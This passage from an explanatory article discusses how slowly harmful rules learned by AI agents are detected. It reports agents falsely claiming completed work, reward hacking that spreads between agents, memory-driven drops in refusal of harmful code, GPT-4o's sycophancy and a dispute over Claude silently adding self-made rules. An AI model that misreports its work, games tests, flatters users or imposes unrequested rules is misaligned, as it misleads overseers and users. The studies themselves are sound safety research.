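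The correction fails if the team calibrates the judge once and applies the result to both groups. Suppose the invented team measured its judge before the rule existed and found a specificity of 85%. The formula turns 75% into 80%, which is right, and 78% into 84%, which is off by 14 points. The apparent benefit has grown from three points to four. If the team calibrates separately on episodes where the rule fires, it finds the specificity of 50% and gets the right answer:

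(0.78 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 70%

In Fiedler's biology case, shared calibration also moved the estimate further from the truth, from −12.7 points to −33.0. Separate calibration moved it to about zero, but the interval was wide (−63.5 to +52.8) because dividing by a factor as small as 0.09 magnifies every error in the calibration set.

A steadier method, PPI++, starts from the trusted scores and uses the judge only to refine them:

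estimate = trusted average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all episodes − judge's average in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's scores track the trusted scores. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate nearly equals the trusted average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In Fiedler's biology case, the method's estimate of +14.9 points had the right sign but was too large.

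The estimate therefore depends mostly on the trusted scores, which cost the most. With trusted scores alone, the invented team must check 290 firings per group. PPI++ could reduce that to about 200, but only if the judge also scores many more firings than the reviewers check. That is easier with constructed scenarios than with ten real firings a day.

Detecting that the rule misleads the judge takes far fewer episodes. Where the rule fires, 15 of every 78 episodes the judge passes (19%) are actually failures, compared with 3 of every 75 (4%) without the rule. Rechecking about 66 passed episodes per group gives the usual 80% chance of detecting that gap. The team has to pick these episodes at random from those the judge passed, because reviewers who look only at complaints and low scores will miss the misjudged ones.

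The better method also needs evidence the judge doesn't have. For the maintenance agent, it could involve running the disputed test many times on the code before and after the change and comparing how often it fails. Having a person read the same record may not be enough. When Rosset and colleagues showed human reviewers the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some reviewers may have deferred to the software, but Rosset and colleagues describe these cases as failures that people had missed.

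### Outcomes that arrive late

Now suppose every score is correct but a bad merge shows up only after 60 days. The invented rule fires ten times a day and causes one extra failure a day, so it will have fired about 600 times and caused about 60 extra failures before the team learns the first outcome.

The delay also lengthens any test. If the team starts a randomised comparison on the first day, it reaches 290 firings per group on day 58 and has the last outcomes on day 118. If it waits until the first bad merges surface, it finishes on day 178, after about 119 extra failures. By then the agent may have rewritten its memory several times, so the result may apply to a version no longer in use.

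The obvious remedy for a late outcome is to use an early measurement, or *surrogate*, in its place. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several surrogates. The analyst uses older data, which include both the surrogates and the late outcome, to estimate the expected late outcome for each pattern of surrogates. This expected value, the *surrogate index*, is then computed for everyone in the new experiment, and its average is compared between the two groups. Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years of data.

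For the maintenance agent, the early measurement could be whether a test fails in the week after a merge. Suppose a test failed after 20% of past episodes, and 40% of those episodes turned out well, compared with 90% of the rest. The index then averages 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, which is the true success rate. If the rule doubles the share of episodes followed by a test failure to 40%, the index falls to 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 90% = 70%, which is also the true rate.

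Using the index is tempting because it could give the team an answer in 23 days. The team waits a week instead of 60 days, and it needs only about 79 firings per group because the index varies less from episode to episode than the outcome does.

But the answer depends on three assumptions: the comparison between the groups is fair, the rule's whole effect passes through the early measurements, and those measurements predict the late outcome as well as they did in the older data. The invented rule would probably break the last two. When a test fails again a few days after the merge, the agent reruns it, sees it pass and dismisses the test as unreliable, so nobody records a warning. If the recorded share of warnings stays at 20%, the index stays at 80% while true success is 70%. If the dismissals push that share down to 15%, the index rises to 82.5%.

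Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative ads, but clickbait raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the site, reduces the error.

A surrogate can be misleading about whether a treatment helps or harms, even when the surrogate affects the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews nearly two decades of attempts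 to state conditions that rule out the paradox.

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked 26 experts from online platforms and universities how often short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs. The experts mostly agreed that this rarely happens. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

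Several of the exceptions involve quality, which makes them more worrying for learned rules. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality checks it used to rank posts, including the one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first searched more to finish the same task, but gradually came back less often. A rule that gets changes merged sooner by skipping a careful check looks more like these cases than a typical Netflix experiment.

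Athey and colleagues point out that the assumptions are untestable in their setup, because no data set contains both the treatment and the late outcome. The team therefore still has to follow some episodes to the end. It can act on the index in the meantime, as long as it keeps collecting the 60-day outcomes for a random share of the firings and compares them with the index's predictions.

### Outcomes that nobody records, or that the agent grades itself

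Many failures are never logged. If customers report one failure in five and the team counts everything else as a success, its scoring has perfect sensitivity and 20% specificity, which gives a factor of 0.2. The invented rule then raises reported failures from 4.00% to 4.02% of episodes, and detecting that takes about 15 million episodes per group. This assumes that customers are as likely to report failures caused by the rule as any others. An intermittent fault is probably harder to notice and to trace to a particular merge, so detection would take even more episodes.

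When nobody else supplies an outcome, developers may fall back on the agent's own account. Several 2026 studies measured how reliable that is.

In Advani's tau2-bench data, agents claimed to have completed an action when they hadn't in 45% of failed airline episodes and 48% of failed retail episodes. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the system. This suggests agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them, though the telecom tasks may differ in other ways. On AppWorld, Advani looked only at types of agent that sometimes admit failure. When these agents failed and reported a status, they still reported success 76% of the time.

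Coding agents have the same problem. Jarmak describes a model that submitted finished work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real developer sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated success.

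In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within what the models can read at once. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. The measure was lenient, since seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. The false claims concealed worse work, as agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

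More capable agents don't necessarily judge their own work more accurately. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 31% of them, and 45% of its claims to have finished were correct. The stronger one solved 80.3%, and 80.7% of its claims were correct, so its claim to have finished a task gave almost no information about whether it had. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. As a score, the stronger agent's claims have a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 10%, for a factor of about 0.02. With that factor, the invented team would need over 3 billion episodes per group. The stronger agent failed only 71 tasks, so the true factor could easily be zero.

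These rates come from very different tests, some of which were deliberately made hard with traps that are less common in ordinary work. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the testers interfered with the websites, in one case by faking a message that a return had gone through. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared at least 99% of these runs complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

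Software can catch many false reports by comparing them with the log of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues' detector does this and scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model given a simple request. Advani's classifier only counts words and phrases, but the 10% of episodes it ranked most suspicious contained 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the episodes the classifier flagged were false alarms.

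Neither method would catch the invented rule. The agent can write that a test failed once, passed on the second run, and the change was then merged, and all of this would match the log. The agent's mistake is to infer that the test was unreliable, and the evidence against that inference appears only when the fault returns.

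## Production faults that monitoring was slow to catch

Companies have published little about how long harmful learned rules stay in use, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of other small faults that got past their tests. Engineers introduced the Anthropic faults described below, and no agent learned them. They show how detection fails, but not how often agents learn bad rules. Like the invented rule, several had a narrow trigger and hardly changed the average.

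### A routing error in 0.8% of requests

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs, and the answers got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, close to the invented rule's trigger rate of 1%. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

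On August 29, a routine change to how the system balanced its load sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests. On September 4, Anthropic deployed a fix, 30 days after the error began.

Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose they succeeded 70% of the time instead of 80%. With 0.8% of requests affected, detecting the error through outcome monitoring would take about 3.9 million requests per group. With 16% affected, it would take about 10,000. The load-balancing change therefore made the error far easier to detect, but a learned rule stays hard to detect if its trigger stays rare.

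The complaints were also confusing because some users got a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic says it was slow to find the problem because it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and because privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes a broken line of code, sees the error and fixes it, a pass/fail test records a success even though the user has lost time.

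Two other bugs overlapped with the routing error. One, released on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic removed it on September 2. The other sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

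On September 9, the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs. The postmortem eight days later listed three.

### A fault that appeared only after an hour's pause

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

One fault affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to it. On March 26, engineers released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

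The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Few of those checks would have included a pause of an hour. An unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10, which was 15 days after release.

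Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging for efforts to find faults by reading rules directly instead of waiting for failures. But Anthropic already knew this code was faulty, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

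Another of the three changes was a deliberate tradeoff. On March 4, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster, accepting the slightly lower scores its tests had shown. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

Outside users could see the decline in their own logs but couldn't explain it. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. The analysis, also posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the update changed only the display and didn't affect the reasoning. Several things had changed at about the same time, so a before-and-after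 comparison couldn't separate their effects, even with this much data.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The third change was a line in the *system prompt*, the instructions that Claude Code gives the model in every session. The line instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no drop in scores, and released it on April 16.

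While investigating the complaints, engineers ran *ablations*, removing lines from the prompt to measure what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, the length limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Running more evaluations makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

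The earlier tests may have missed the drop because they covered the wrong tasks or because they were too small. At the median noise level Bjarnason and colleagues measured in coding agents, running each version once on 500 tasks would detect a three-point drop about 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target, would take four runs, or 2,000 episodes, per version.

Outside testers would have had the same difficulty. One public tracker runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the score has to change by about 13.8 points in a day, or 4.8 points over 350 tasks, to be statistically significant. The length limit was in use for four days, enough for about 200 tasks, so the threshold would be roughly 7 points. A co-author of the SWE-bench coding benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day instead,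 in a forum thread about an earlier Claude Code fault that Thariq of the Claude Code team said had lasted two days.

A team could use ablation on an agent's memory by treating each learned rule as a line. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the agent on a fixed set of tasks with its full memory.
2. Remove one rule and run the same tasks again.
3. Put the rule back, remove the next one, and repeat until every rule has had its turn.
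4. Investigate the rules whose removal raises the score.

The team doesn't have to suspect a particular rule in advance. It also tests each rule alongside all the others. The length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone could have made it look harmless.

The number of episodes needed grows with the number of rules. For a memory with 50 rules, the team needs 51 versions of the agent, and running each version four times on 500 tasks takes 102,000 episodes. Even if every rule is harmless, two or three will appear to change the score by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to about 5%, the team needs nine runs per version, or 229,500 episodes.

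That is enough to find a rule that lowers the score by three points on average. A system-prompt line is present in every session, so it can affect results across the whole test set, but the invented rule fires too rarely to do so. Ablation can find such a rule in a reasonable number of runs only if the team uses tasks that make it fire, ideally comparing the same task with and without the rule.

Removing one rule at a time also fails when the memory contains two versions of the same bad advice. If either version is removed, the agent can still follow the other, so the score doesn't change and both appear harmless.

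### Codex faults that depended on the user's machine

In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse. The team's own use of Codex and its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. The team investigated anyway. They changed the feedback command so they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it, and ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware (Tibo and the Codex team, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025).

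The separate evaluations showed that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team stopped using it. The team also found a subtle bug in the code that keeps the model's output in a set format, and later confirmed that this bug explained users' reports of the model switching languages mid-answer. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team didn't find one large fault that explained all the complaints.

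Monitoring had missed at least one narrow fault. Since October 1, a security routine in Codex had been deleting settings that tell programs where to find shared code libraries. Most users didn't depend on those settings, but for some who did, especially in scientific computing, programs that Codex ran switched to much slower libraries without any error message. In one benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

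An outside user, johnzfitch, found the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the first affected release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch describes matching the date of the code change with scattered reports of missing settings, then writing a short test that displayed the settings inside Codex. Anyone with the right set-up could reproduce the fault in minutes. It might never have shown up in success rates, because a slow calculation can still give the right answer.

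### A harmful update and a harmless habit

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, caused a fault that affected far more people and was still hard to see in the metrics. The fault was *sycophancy*, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a potential safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

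OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most automated evaluations of the new model version looked good, and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the positive results. It completed the release on April 25, saw by April 27 that the behavior was unacceptable, and began a full rollback the next day.

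Adding more users to the A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The problem came partly from user approval, because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from. The refund rule went wrong in the same way, by treating customer satisfaction as evidence of good service. OpenAI had also tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they caused the problem.

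In a second OpenAI case, which did no comparable harm, the company's models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT after that release. OpenAI noticed the increase because a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of the model's verbal habits. The increase didn't look alarming at the time.

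OpenAI found the source only after GPT-5.4, about four months later, when it compared different parts of its traffic. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of the traffic. A training score meant to encourage this personality favored answers with creature words over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked.

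The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then became training examples, which strengthened the habit. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it was already training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too.

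The goblin habit is closer to a learned rule than the Anthropic faults are, because the model acquired it from feedback on its own answers. But that feedback changed the model itself, so a developer can't remove the habit by deleting a line from a memory file. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count because software can search for the word, whereas a bad decision about a test result contains no such distinctive word.

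### How long the faults lasted

Unless noted otherwise, the table gives the time from release to fix or rollback, because the companies didn't always publish when they found the cause.

| Fault | Share affected | Time to detection or fix | What the monitors showed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 30 days | Evaluations missed it | User reports and an investigation |
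| Claude, foreign characters | Not published | 8 days | Evaluations missed it | The same investigation |
| Claude, dropped words | Not published | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | Evaluations missed it | The investigation, then user reports about Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | Users on the default setting | 34 days | Slightly lower scores, which Anthropic accepted | User complaints |
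| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Sessions idle for over an hour | 15 days | Reviews and tests passed | User reports and an investigation |
| Claude Code, length limit | Sessions with the new prompt | 4 days | No drop in weeks of testing | Removing prompt lines on broader evaluations |
| Codex, language switching | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published | Main metrics looked normal | The team's investigation, which later matched the bug to user reports |
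| Codex, deleted settings | Certain library set-ups | 99 days until discovery | An investigation in October missed it | An outside user's test |
| ChatGPT, sycophancy | Users of the updated GPT-4o | 2 days after full release until discovery | Good evaluations and A/B test | Early use and user feedback |
| ChatGPT, goblins (harmless) | 2.5% of responses had 66.7% of mentions | About 4 months from first count to cause | An increase that didn't look alarming | Comparing personalities |

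User reports helped expose most of these faults because the individual effects were often obvious, such as Korean text in the middle of an English answer. The invented rule would produce far fewer useful reports because its one extra failure a day looks like any other bug. Most teams also have far fewer users than Anthropic or OpenAI.

The times in the table probably also underestimate how long faults take to find, because the companies could only describe faults that somebody had found. The list leaves out any undetected faults that are still present or that disappeared when a new version replaced the old one.

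A dispute in November 2026 is closer to the case of an agent acting on its own rules, but it has no comparable figures. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) reports that Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating platform, accused Claude of silently adding rules to the company's software that ignored users' stated skin-tone preferences. Other people objected to the feature itself, so they might not have called the result a failure.

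Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus wrote that some of the recent complaints looked like cases where Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". The suggested remedy was to ask Claude to review and remove those rules, which works only if Claude can recognise which are wrong.

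## How a wrong rule spreads while it is too rare to notice

Even when someone recognises a wrong rule and deletes it, the error can survive. By then the agent may have stored many episodes in which it followed the rule, and may have written new rules from them.

In the invented example, each episode in which the maintenance agent follows its rule about failing tests goes into memory. Seven in ten of these episodes end in success, so most of the records look like good examples of how to handle a failing test. Later the agent reads a batch of these records and writes another lesson, perhaps that network tests often fail for no reason and need no investigation. The new lesson covers situations that the old one didn't, and the agent now merges bad changes in those too.

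Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. The path looks like this:

stored rule → episode → records the agent retrieves → new rule

The new rule is a *descendant* of the stored one. A model can write it without the old rule in its input, because the agent's actions already reflect the old rule's advice. Deleting the old rule therefore leaves the stored episodes and the descendants in place, and someone has to find and remove them separately.

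### The chance of a bad descendant

Wang and colleagues split the process into exposure, generation and admission to memory. They flag a rule as suspect if the agent did worse in test episodes that retrieved it than in those that didn't. For each new lesson, let:

- E be the chance that the lesson draws on at least one episode in which the agent had a flagged rule in its prompt
- G be the chance that the lesson is itself flagged, given that exposure
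- A be the chance that the lesson enters memory, given both

chance of storing a flagged descendant = E × G × A

Suppose the invented agent writes ten lessons a day, with E at 5%, G at 30% and A at 80%. The product is 1.2%, so the agent stores a flagged descendant about every eight days. The team could prevent this by leaving exposed episodes out of lesson-writing, which makes E zero, or by rejecting every flagged lesson, which makes A zero. Rejecting them is hard when the harm is mild, because the team has to notice the harm first.

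The formula doesn't show that errors multiply, or even that the old rule caused the new one, because the agent might write just as many bad lessons from episodes that no flagged rule had affected. To check, Wang and colleagues compared descendants that had a flagged parent with descendants that had none. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, descendants with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points.

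They warn that this evidence is observational. The agent will do badly on hard tasks whatever it retrieves, so a parent rule and its descendant could both be flagged even if neither is harmful. The comparison also omits the number of rules in each group, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to chance.

### Keeping rules or discarding them

The same paper has better evidence on whether an agent should store rules at all. Wang and colleagues gave agents ten rounds of 50 training tasks, let them update their memory during training, and then tested them on new tasks with the memory frozen. They used three models and three benchmarks covering household chores, online shopping and the ScienceWorld laboratory.

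Agents that stored only rules succeeded in 49.0% of the test tasks on average, compared with 49.3% for agents that stored both rules and episodes and 53.5% for agents that stored only episodes. The best design, at 59.9%, also stored only episodes, but could write a temporary rule from them for each new task and then discard it.

A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept or discarded the rules it wrote. Discarding them raised success in all four settings. Llama-4-Scout gained 28.0 points on chores and 12.3 on shopping, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained 3.3 on chores and 6.7 on shopping.

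These results favour temporary rules, but they don't show that inherited errors caused the difference. A rule written for the task at hand may fit it better than an older one. Temporary rules can also influence later rules, because they affect episodes that the agent stores.

Screening new rules gave mixed results. In a smaller shopping test, GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule before the agent stored it. Success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only rules. When Wang and colleagues added the vetted rules to the agent that used temporary rules, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They give no measure of uncertainty for this test.

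### Copying old episodes

An agent that stores no rules can still repeat its mistakes by imitating old episodes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrieve similar past tasks as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which the paper calls *experience-following*. This helps when the stored output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the new episode is also stored, the agent then has two bad examples to retrieve.

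They tried four policies for deciding what enters memory, starting each agent with the same set of examples. One agent answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third classified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
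| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes with a correct result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every episode to memory did worse than adding nothing, though only slightly worse in the network-attack task. Adding only correct episodes did best in every task, and in the driving task the agent kept improving as its memory grew. So the same copying habit can help the agent if a good check controls which episodes enter memory.

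But the strict check compared each result with a known right answer, which a deployed agent rarely has. The language model's approval was a weaker substitute, and in the driving task the agent did worse with it than when it added nothing. The invented maintenance agent would have a similar problem, because a bad merge looks like a success until the fault returns.

*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check new rules. When a weak agent fails a task, a stronger model attempts the same task and writes a rule from the difference between the two attempts. The weak agent then tries again with the rule, which enters the library only if this attempt succeeds. This check would keep out many useless rules, but it would miss the rule about failing tests because that rule works in the cases it came from and causes harm in others.

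### Errors in skill libraries

*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents as they built a library of skills. The benchmark has 166 office-style tasks in 20 families, and the tasks in a family share a basic workflow. An agent starts each family with an empty library. After each task, it sees what the automatic checker found wrong and edits the library before the next task.

Once an agent had written an incorrect skill, the mistake often carried over to later tasks in the same family. Zhao and colleagues found this by reading the agents' logs, and they don't give a count. They also found that nearly all the models could write skills, but differed mainly in whether they could repair a bad one.

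Claude Opus 4.6 did this best. In one family of spreadsheet tasks, it learned that its software saved formulas without their calculated results, so the checker read the cells as empty. It then rewrote the skill to add the results. With a library, its success rate over the whole benchmark rose from 62.7% to 71.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex's rate fell from 52.4% to 46.4% with a library, although it used its skills in 85% of tasks.

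Of the 11 models, six improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. Most of these changes are small for a test of 166 tasks. Even Opus 4.6 gained only 14 tasks, about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are treated as separate groups.

These agents could also repair bad skills more easily than most deployed agents can. After every task, they received the checker's report of what was wrong, and the next task used the same workflow, so a bad skill could fail again immediately. A rule that fires once in a thousand episodes is corrected far less often.

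A skill library can also get worse without any single skill being badly wrong. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) describes an agent that keeps adding skills and never retires any. The software retrieves the right skill less often and inserts skills where they don't belong, and performance stops improving. The problem was visible in logs of what each skill contributed before it showed up in the final scores.

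Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by retiring skills with poor outcomes, capping the number of active skills and guiding how the agent wrote new ones. The share of hard programming problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the later part of a 100-round run. Retiring skills too early was slightly harmful.

### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues, who described the refund heuristic, call it *misevolution* when an agent changes in harmful ways as it learns from its own work. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on the ordinary software problems in SWE-bench Verified and summarised the strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to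 20.6%.

This effect is large, but a team that tracked only how many bugs the agent fixed would have had no reason to suspect it. The experiment doesn't show which lesson was responsible. It compares prompts with and without memory, so some of the drop in refusals may come from adding coding advice of any kind. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision brought the refusal rate back up to only 66.9%.

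The refund heuristic appeared in a different experiment, the run of 100 simulated customer-service rounds. The agent's behavior looked stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The refund that led to the heuristic occurred in the ten rounds before that, which makes a sudden change plausible.

Shao and colleagues tested the agent with only ten queries every ten rounds. If an agent gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, all ten answers will be safe in about 60% of checks. Ten safe answers are compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 26%, using the usual 95% limit. Fifty safe answers over five checks would lower that limit to about 6%, but only if the rate had stayed the same throughout. The rate could therefore have risen slowly before round 60 without being detected, and a single run can't show how often such jumps happen.

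### Cheating that passes between agents

When several agents share a memory, one agent's mistake can become an example for the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent got a programming task in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to special-case that test. Agents could also report the problem and stop.

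When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

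These agents broke an explicit rule, whereas the maintenance agent makes an honest mistake. The cases are similar because the invented agent's memory is full of merged changes that count as successes, and an accepted example was what persuaded Vaid's agents most. In most of the experiments, though, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

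### When errors die out

In several cases in the same experiments, the cheating didn't spread. When the networked agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. In another experiment, a fresh agent given only the written notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the notes came from an agent that had seen an empty record. Those notes are the closest thing in the study to a learned rule, and very little of the cheating spread through them.

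Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A teammate's warning that named the faulty test and the rule held cheating to 20% when nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, but the same warning left it at 82% after acceptance.

Errors can also fade by themselves. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in each of 144 simulated conversations and followed it for 12 turns. They used two small models and analyzed only the conversations in which the error had reached the memory. One turn later, the error raised the share of answers containing it by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. After 12 turns, the increase was 4 and 7 points, respectively.

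The error gradually disappeared from a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, but a memory that stored each exchange as a separate entry kept it. A direct question could sometimes bring the error back even after it had vanished from ordinary answers, so correct answers didn't prove that the memory was free of it. Restoring the memory removed 70% of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 28%, and restoring both removed 98%.

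Feedback can affect whether an error fades or grows. Xie and colleagues also tested agents with misleading memories on health, finance and similar questions, adding each agent's answers to its memory after every round. When simulated users rewarded risky answers, Qwen3-235B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 77% in the first round to 83% in the third. Without such feedback, its rate was 77% in both rounds, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 84% to 80%.

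A wrong rule is therefore least likely to spread when its failures show up quickly, the agent stores only episodes with trustworthy scores, and new tasks differ from old ones. The rule about failing tests has little of this protection, because its failures show up late, most of its episodes succeed, and tests fail in much the same way every week.

### How growth affects detection

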